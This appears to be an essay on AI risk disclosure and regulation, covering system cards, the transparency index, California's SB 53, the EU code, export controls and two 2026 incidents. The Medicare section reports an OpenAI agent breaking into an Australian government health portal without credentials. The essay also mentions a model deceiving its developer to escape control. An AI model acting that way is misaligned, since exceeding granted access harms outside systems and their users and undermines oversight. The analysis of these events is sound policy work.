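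Another laboratory could criticise the reasoning after reading the card, but it would need Anthropic's cooperation to check the result, because the company controls access to Mythos 5.

The card still has value, since critics could not have objected to the verdict without it. Three additions would make the section much more useful: a probability that the model had crossed the threshold, the result that would have changed the verdict, and a statement from an outside expert who had seen the full data. The first two would give attackers almost nothing. (Cyber sections can have similar gaps, as with the missing error rates for Mythos Preview.)

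### Scoring the companies' openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what each disclosed about how it built its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that took part could point to information that an outsider might miss, so the scores may partly reflect willingness to cooperate.

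The average transparency score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The drop overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers had also changed the questions and added companies. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they had done to reduce them.

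Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, with little pressure from the industry as a whole. If unravelling worked, customers would treat the two companies' silence as an admission, which would give both a strong reason to disclose.

Buyers may supply some of the missing pressure to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling only to other businesses are considerably more open. On the "upstream" questions, about what goes into building a model, these four companies averaged roughly five times as many points as the nine that sell to consumers or to both. A business customer can send a questionnaire and refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers. The gap fits Grossman and Milgrom's theory quite well, although four companies are a small sample and IBM may account for much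 of the difference.

The index is a limited guide to dangerous capabilities. It covers other subjects besides danger, and companies earn points for disclosures even when outsiders can't confirm them. It scored 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so it doesn't measure the disclosures that accompanied Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Who is the disclosure for?

A system card is a poor way for users to find out what a model will do with a particular request. Fable 5's card described the limits on building language models, which were initially invisible, but users couldn't tell from it when the limits were affecting their work.

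Regulators need raw results, including failures, and prompt reports of accidents. Companies may be franker with them in private because rivals and journalists won't see the disclosures. But the public then has to trust the regulators as well as the companies, as it must with the unpublished US framework for reviewing models.

Rivals read system cards closely. If a card explains how testers got the best performance from a model, competitors can learn to do the same, and even the announcement that a model can do something lets them know it is possible. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to omit test methods, but outsiders need those details to check a claim.

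A US company that offers shares to the public must tell investors about the material risks to its business, under the heading "risk factors". The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a material falsehood in the offering document, or over an omission that makes it misleading. A company may therefore have to pay damages if it leaves out a risk that comes true, but listing too many risks rarely hurts it. So lawyers list almost every risk, often without saying how likely any of them is.

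A warning of catastrophe in an offering document could be there only to limit liability. If so, it is weak evidence of what managers believe, and equally weak evidence for the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic talk about danger to help their share offerings. The same warnings in advertisements or sales presentations would support that charge much better.

Courts do not let companies describe an event as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for describing security failures as a possibility when it already knew of one at its Google+ network. By the same logic, OpenAI would take a legal risk if it told investors that its agents might enter other organisations' systems but did not mention that they already had. Securities law can require companies to disclose facts that a system card leaves out, but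 only if those facts matter to the share price.

### What California requires

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It is an attempt to supply some of what the theory of unravelling takes for granted. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out what goes to the public and what stays with the state:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
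|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety framework, including how it sets thresholds | The public | Review at least once a year; changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement | The public | By the day a new model is deployed |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | The state's emergency office, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
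| Critical safety incidents | The emergency office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though smaller developers that train the largest models must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. A system card counts as publication if it contains the required information.

The law requires only summaries. They don't have to include a comparison group, an error rate or the raw data, so Anthropic's section on Mythos 5 would probably satisfy the law. A developer must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use any.

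Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years. Trade secrets are the most flexible ground, because a test method can be both commercially valuable and essential to checking a safety claim. Martinez (2025), in a law review blog post, finds it unclear which justifications are enough when a redaction concerns another company's secrets.

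The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law classes as large.

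A ban on lying in risk disclosures helps only if someone can detect the lies. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since adopted two laws on independent AI auditors. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they create a framework for audits and a state registry of auditors.

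The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, which recommended the principle "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues of how the state is applying that principle. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and think its main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws, since legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed.

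They find that most of the remaining work is in verification. They write that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state also has to decide how officials should sort the incident reports they receive and how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, since a vague framework is easy to comply with.

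Since the study was done, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California emergency office that receives the reports. The study discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that they changed its conclusions. But they show how few people have the expertise to write, apply and assess these rules, which makes independent criticism harder to find.

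### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public product. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages:

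- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
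- On 19 September, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

The Australian public learned on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Unravelling could not work here because nobody in Canberra knew that OpenAI had anything to report. Its silence looked the same as that of a company whose agents had done nothing.

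OpenAI also described the incident differently to the agency and to the public. In its email to the agency, it said that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, had read parts of internal program files and had created a small test file. In a later public statement, it said that its models had "attempted to look up answers" and had taken unintended actions. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a reader would learn only from the email that this was a break-in. In both, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

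Security is a poor explanation for OpenAI's delay in telling the agency about the flaw. A private message would not have helped any attacker, and it would have let the agency fix the flaw sooner. The flaw stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded it.

OpenAI may have delayed notifying Australia to protect its own interests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that the company is courting Australia as a site for data centres and helping to build a large one outside Sydney. But OpenAI was also sorting through billions of test runs and may have waited until it understood the problem. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, hinted at this when he told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).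 OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the company's response as well as for the breach. Messages sent between 12 August and 10 September would help distinguish the two explanations, especially if they showed engineers asking to notify Australia and lawyers or publicists telling them to wait.

The government had its own reasons to control the news. On 18 September a staff member in the responsible minister's office saw that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents and asked whether it would publish this one. The agency's security chief replied that he would seek a commitment from the company to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The portal was offline by then, but staff were still examining its code. Officials might have wanted to finish that work first, or to avoid learning about their own breach from the press.

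SB 53 would probably not have forced an earlier disclosure. Its "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach doesn't obviously fit any of these. Even if it did, OpenAI would have reported it to a California state office, and the report would have been exempt from the state's public-records law. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

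### The unnamed cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers (2026) reports that their joint statement did not name the affected systems. The agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but urged organisations to upgrade faster. The NSA gave a stronger warning on its own website, where it said the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat" (Associated Press, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, carried by WPXI).

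Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency designed to resist quantum computers. They also said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

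The case for keeping the methods secret is strong, because naming the weakest system would tell attackers where to start. Software makers can often repair an ordinary flaw in days or weeks, but replacing cryptography means changing equipment and programs across the internet. US and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new cryptography won't protect the copies they already have.

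Secrecy also makes planning harder for defenders. A hospital or bank that can't replace everything at once would want to know what to replace first, but the agencies gave no timetable or technical requirements. They did point organisations to the post-quantum standards, which are unaffected, so a hospital or bank can begin the move even though it doesn't have enough information to set priorities.

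The public can't check whether the discoveries are as serious as the companies imply. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", but couldn't give details. His company and the agencies provide some outside confirmation, but they have their own interests. Cloudflare sells security services. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer some weaknesses to stay secret. Its call for everyone to upgrade counts against that suspicion, because an upgrade would also stop the NSA from exploiting the weakness.

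OpenAI and Anthropic are also moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive, and a company that had invented the danger for publicity would have little reason to make it. Anthropic had also published research on weaknesses in cryptography that attackers could not yet exploit in practice. It seems to have been more willing to publish when the immediate danger was lower, as a company worried about attackers would be.

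### Telling security from self-protection

The simplest way to judge whether information should be withheld is to ask who could use it. A good reason for withholding methods may not apply to dates, and vice versa.

| Withheld fact | Value to an attacker | Who else could use it | Whom it might embarrass |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to attack the cryptography | High | Experts checking the claim | The companies, if they exaggerated |
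| Which systems are weak | High | Organisations deciding what to replace first | Nobody obvious |
| When the companies found the weaknesses | Low | Anyone checking that they reported "promptly" | The companies, if they were slow |
| The Medicare flaw, before 10 September | None, if OpenAI told only the agency | The agency, which could have closed the hole | OpenAI |

The first two rows support the security explanation. Withholding the discovery dates is harder to justify. The dates might help an adversary estimate how capable a model has to be to find such weaknesses, but their more obvious use is to show how long the companies took to tell the government.

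A second test is whether the secrecy has an end. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Cryptographic repairs may take years, but a company could name a date or condition for releasing the details, such as the completion of upgrades at major banks. OpenAI and Anthropic set no such date or condition in their joint statement.

It also helps if someone without a stake has seen the full record. SB 53 makes this possible for redacted documents by requiring developers to keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions. No similar arrangement is publicly known for the cryptography discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic could show their discovery dates to an independent cryptographer, who could tell the public, without revealing anything about the attack, whether "promptly" meant days or months.

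## How do lawmakers decide which harms count?

California's SB 53 imposes duties only for what it calls "catastrophic risk", so it probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Other AI safety laws depend on similar definitions. These laws do not require companies to test for or report harms that fall outside the definitions, however serious or well documented.

### The laws side by side

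The European Union's AI Act has the broadest wording. It defines a *systemic risk* as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

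Developers can sign the Act's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks, which the table lists beside the American definitions. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Law | Scale of harm | Named causes | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code (2024–25) | No figure | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their revenue |
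| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties (no number) or $500 million in damage | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other harms of similar gravity | Makers of very large models that cost over $100 million to train |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Makers of very large models, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
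| New York RAISE Act, as legislators passed it (June 2025) | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | Companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train such models |

New York's version never took effect in that form. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with California's, including the figure of 50 people and the revenue limit.

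These laws also exempt some government activity, as securitisation theory would predict. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes harm from lawful federal government activity.

Three invented events show how much a law's wording affects which harms count. The laws concern the risk of future events, so "yes" means a developer would have to take this kind of event into account.

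| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | EU code's four risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a cult expert help with a nerve agent, which kills 60 people | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| A gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, causing $700 million in damage | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Many employers use a model that wrongly rejects 200,000 job applicants, who lose $10,000 each | No | No | No | No |

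Together, the applicants lose $2 billion, nearly three times the damage to the grid. SB 53 does not count their loss because the loss builds up over many decisions and discrimination is not a cause named in the law.

The grid attack would fall outside SB 53 even if it caused $5 billion in damage, because people supervised the model throughout. SB 1047 had covered models that give precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers expert help with weapons but not with hacking, although help for human hackers is one of the main dangers developers test for.

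### How discrimination left the EU's main list

The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting of the code, and around 1,000 people and organisations took part. The first draft, in November 2024, listed the four systemic risks in the final code and two more, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, in March 2025, automated research was no longer a separate item and discrimination had moved to a list of risks for developers to consider. The final code, in July 2025, kept the shorter compulsory list. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include threats to non-discrimination and privacy. Discrimination can therefore still count, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

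In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object that assessing threats to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. They argued that a code should not narrow a law that legislators had agreed on. Civil-society groups made the same complaint.

The legal case for the change rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Biased hiring software existed long before today's models, and the Act regulates AI used in hiring and lending under separate rules for high-risk systems. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination in discussing systemic risks, so legislators had not clearly ruled them out. Manipulation also stayed on the compulsory list, even though weaker models can manipulate people too.

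Companies had good access to the drafters. The Commission held separate workshops where the makers of large models met the chairs, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. Google and Meta attacked the drafts in public, but Google's complaints centred on copyright and outside testing. Showing that companies got discrimination removed from the compulsory list would require their written comments on the earlier drafts and the chairs' notes on why they moved it. The chairs may instead have shared the field's usual focus on sudden catastrophe, as the Berkeley researchers did in their first draft of risk thresholds.

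The companies also lost some arguments. Three months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, OpenAI agreed to sign a code that requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care against critical harm. It let the attorney general sue developers that failed to meet these requirements. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle such risks.

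In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. Legislators amended the bill in August, largely as Anthropic had asked, and the company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A written request followed by a matching amendment is the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss look for. Here it shows influence over enforcement, but the list of harms stayed much the same.

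Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and applies most of its duties only to developers above a certain revenue. His stated objections therefore explain little of the difference between the two bills.

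The largest change was to companies' obligations. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and general duty of care, and relied mainly on publication and incident reports. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. The leading developers already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 burdened them far less than SB 1047 would have.

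This history fits corrosive capture, in which companies weaken a rule, better than it fits Stigler's theory. Three of the largest developers fought the stricter bill, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large companies. But the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto recommended transparency backed by verification, and a cautious legislature might start with that recommendation even without pressure from industry.

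SB 53 narrowed SB 1047's definition of harm by doubling the damage threshold and removing the open-ended category of other grave harms. But it also broadened the definition by replacing "mass casualties" with a fairly low casualty threshold and adding escape from human control. Companies would probably not have asked for that last addition if they had dictated the wording.

SB 1047 left out discrimination and job losses from the start. Wiener and his allies wrote the bill to address catastrophes because those were what worried them. One of its sponsors was the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of human extinction. Lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Meta cannot easily explain the omission, because all three opposed the bill.

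### What the evidence of influence can show

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. They counted how many interviews mentioned each channel:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
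| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The most common answer was agenda-setting, which includes steering policy discussions towards some problems and away from others. It could therefore affect which harms legislators think of before they draft anything. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that overemphasize certain goals.

The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Fifteen experts can also share a mistaken belief, particularly if they read the same articles. Wei and colleagues published in October 2024, before SB 53 and the final EU code, so their interviews can suggest how companies might have affected those texts but cannot show that they did.

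*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more critical paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, has the same limitation. The researchers map what they call industry interference and government complicity, and they identified 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. But Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, said in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at corporate capture and citizens' loss of influence.

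Information management came up in nine of Wei's interviews and is easier to examine directly. If companies steer regulators by supplying most of the technical material, their submissions should contain a lot of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

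This result is useful but limited evidence against one version of the capture story. A company that writes much longer comments could still supply more evidence in total, and it may save its most persuasive material for private meetings. Tran and colleagues claim only that public comments alone do not appear to be a means of information capture. They also studied federal agencies, whereas legislators and the EU's appointed experts wrote the definitions in the first table.

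Comparing drafts of a policy comes closer to showing what caused it to change. In an interview in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers from the firm Cravath say President Trump nearly issued Executive Order 14409 in May, but the White House pulled it over concerns that it would hold back innovation. The version he signed in June cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30 to address industry concerns. If the lawyers are right, companies changed the policy within weeks. The change reduced the time officials had to examine a model but didn't affect which capabilities would qualify it for examination.

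Lobbying records show how much companies spent but little about what they asked for. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Anthropic went from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million on all issues, including AI. Federal disclosures list the bills and subjects that a company lobbied on, but they don't have to state its position, so they can't show whether anyone asked Congress to leave out discrimination. Companies also lobby more when legislators propose more bills, so rising spending may be a response to new rules as much as an attempt to write them.

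Election spending in 2026 went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one light national framework instead of separate state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. These are early figures for money raised, given or planned, so they understate what the groups could spend by November.

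The 2026 spending came too late to affect the wording of SB 53 or the EU code, but the threat of it could have influenced New York. In November 2025 Leading the Future named Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, as its first target, and Hochul agreed to the rewrite the next month. She may have wanted to match California anyway, since two different sets of rules would burden companies without protecting anyone better. If the threat kept other legislators from introducing bills, those bills would be hard to count.

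The election result doesn't show that the money worked, either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that over half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A group that spent heavily against strict AI laws evidently did not prevent this, though it may still have protected particular candidates. Both camps also supported people in each party, so the national result is a poor measure of either side's success.

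### Other reasons for a short list

A legislator with no ties to industry might also prefer a narrow definition. Companies can face large penalties under these laws, so they need to know in advance what the law covers. "More than 50 people" is much easier to apply than "society as a whole". But this certainty requires an arbitrary cut-off, so SB 53 treats an incident that injures 51 people differently from one that injures 50.

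Discrimination also has its own laws. According to Slaughter and May, Colorado, California, New York and Texas have enacted risk-based AI rules, while Illinois regulates AI in employment and recruitment. (Illinois deals with the most advanced models separately, in SB 315.) Putting the duty on employers can make sense, because they know what the job requires and decide whom to reject. The argument is weaker for harms that start with the developer, for example if one model's bias affects thousands of employers. This approach also doesn't prevent job losses, because no discrimination law stops a company from replacing its whole workforce if it does so without discriminating.

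In Congress, the need for votes may best explain which harms count. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress supports a bill, it needs 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin fears that winning those votes would mean weakening the rules until they are of little use.

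Catastrophic risks are more likely than civil rights to attract Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for requiring risk frameworks from the developers of the most advanced models. It lists civil rights and workers' welfare among the subjects that the Democratic majorities are likely to press. If a federal bill that needs Republican votes leaves out harms to civil rights and workers, but Democratic states' laws include them, that would suggest that the need for votes explains lawmakers' choices better than lobbying does.

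The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, may soon provide a small test of whether the need for Republican votes explains why these bills focus on catastrophic harms. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new AI. Trahan can apparently ask for more now, but the additions in that report still concern the most advanced models, not discrimination or jobs. So the need for Republican votes can't be the only reason that catastrophic harms dominate these bills.

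AI companies also disagree too much for "the industry" to have written the list. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing campaigns, and Anthropic endorsed a California bill that OpenAI would not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out competitors. It also predicts that many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and schools, would pressure an AI regulator. This weakens the claim that developers want regulation to keep competitors out, but not the claim that they want less regulation. Companies that disagree about catastrophic risk may still all be content to leave job losses off the list.

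### Renaming the technology

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The order, published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. For now, the new term has the same meaning as the old one, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition covers both software that ranks job applicants and a model that can break into a power grid.

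The new name is confusing because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan by two progressive legislators to ban superintelligence. If federal law adopted Trump's usage, a ban on "super intelligence" would appear to forbid every chatbot and spam filter, so its supporters would need another term for the systems they want to ban.

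The White House attributes the name change to accuracy, saying in a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of current technology. Hindustan Times instead describes the purpose as improving public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Trump's complaint that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" supports both explanations, since it concerns both accuracy and marketing.

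The order asks for a new legal definition, which could affect which harms count. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose one that reflects the capabilities described in the order's first section, which praises AI's contribution to creativity, science and medicine and mentions no dangers. A definition limited to the most impressive systems might exclude ordinary hiring software from laws that now cover it, while a broader one might bring in more products. Mondaq expects the order to mainly affect laws about research, computer chips and technical standards, so the immediate effect on discrimination would probably be small.

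Trump has tried to spread the term "super intelligence" beyond the government. In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates company disclosures to investors, would soon require it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details, and a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge.

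Kratsios's proposal was due by 28 November, but no text was publicly known by 4 December. He may have sent it privately. The order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

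## Why do export controls count computing power instead of harm?

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, but its duties begin only when a developer uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. US export controls rely even more heavily on measures of computing power. A company may need a licence because of how fast a chip runs or how much computing power a data centre gives to Chinese companies, even if nobody has shown that the buyer would do harm.

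*Training compute* is the total number of operations a computer performs while training a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

### How a research result became a legal limit

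The legal use of compute grew out of research on *scaling laws*, according to Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*. Researchers at Baidu and then at OpenAI found that models improve fairly predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. They measured improvement by *loss*, which for a language model is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In its simplest form, the relationship is

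*L* = *a* / *C*ᵇ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If *b* is 0.05, about the value OpenAI's researchers found in 2020, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

A company can use this formula to plan an expensive training run, but it doesn't predict whether the model could help make a nerve agent. Other researchers reported that some abilities appeared suddenly in larger models. Gupta and Reddie think this made it natural for policymakers to fear "crossing the line" and to look for that line in the amount of compute.

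Compute was also practical for export officials to control. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, argued that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, and that compute gave the United States its most durable advantage. Few countries can make advanced chips, and officials can inspect a shipment of chips at a border, which they can't do with an algorithm.

| Measure | What triggers it | Stated worry |
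|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | A chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips | China's military modernisation |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Exporting advanced chips, or the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Adversaries using advanced AI for weapons and cyberattacks |
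| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Supplying chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, large amounts of computing power | Foreign actors using US technology to threaten national security |

In every row the worry is about what somebody might do, while the trigger is mainly a quantity of equipment or arithmetic.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 placed fairly light duties on developers whose models exceeded its compute threshold. They had to tell the government what training they planned, how they protected the model weights and what results their safety tests produced. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters evidently knew that the same amount of compute could be more dangerous in some fields than in others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

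The Commerce Department's diffusion rule, issued days before Biden left office, used the same figure for a much stronger control. Developers previously had to report a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to Washington, but they would now need a licence to send its weights to many countries. Close allies had easier access to chips and model weights, countries of concern faced denials, and most others received quotas of computing power.

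### Gupta and Reddie's objection

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, use "LLM Mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. (An LLM is a large language model.) Their argument has four steps:

1. US policy has no settled definition of what it means to "weaponise" AI, so officials have no agreed harm to measure.
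2. Agencies need something they can count and enforce, so they regulate compute.
3. Without a defined harm to check the limit against, controlling compute becomes the goal.
4. Data centres and chips involve huge investments, so the debate turns to sales, competitiveness and diplomacy. Officials can then move the limit without showing that the danger has changed.

Gupta and Reddie's main evidence for the last step is the Commerce Department's announcement in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule. The department emphasised burdens on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations. They object that the department did not address the weapons and misuse that the rule was supposed to prevent.

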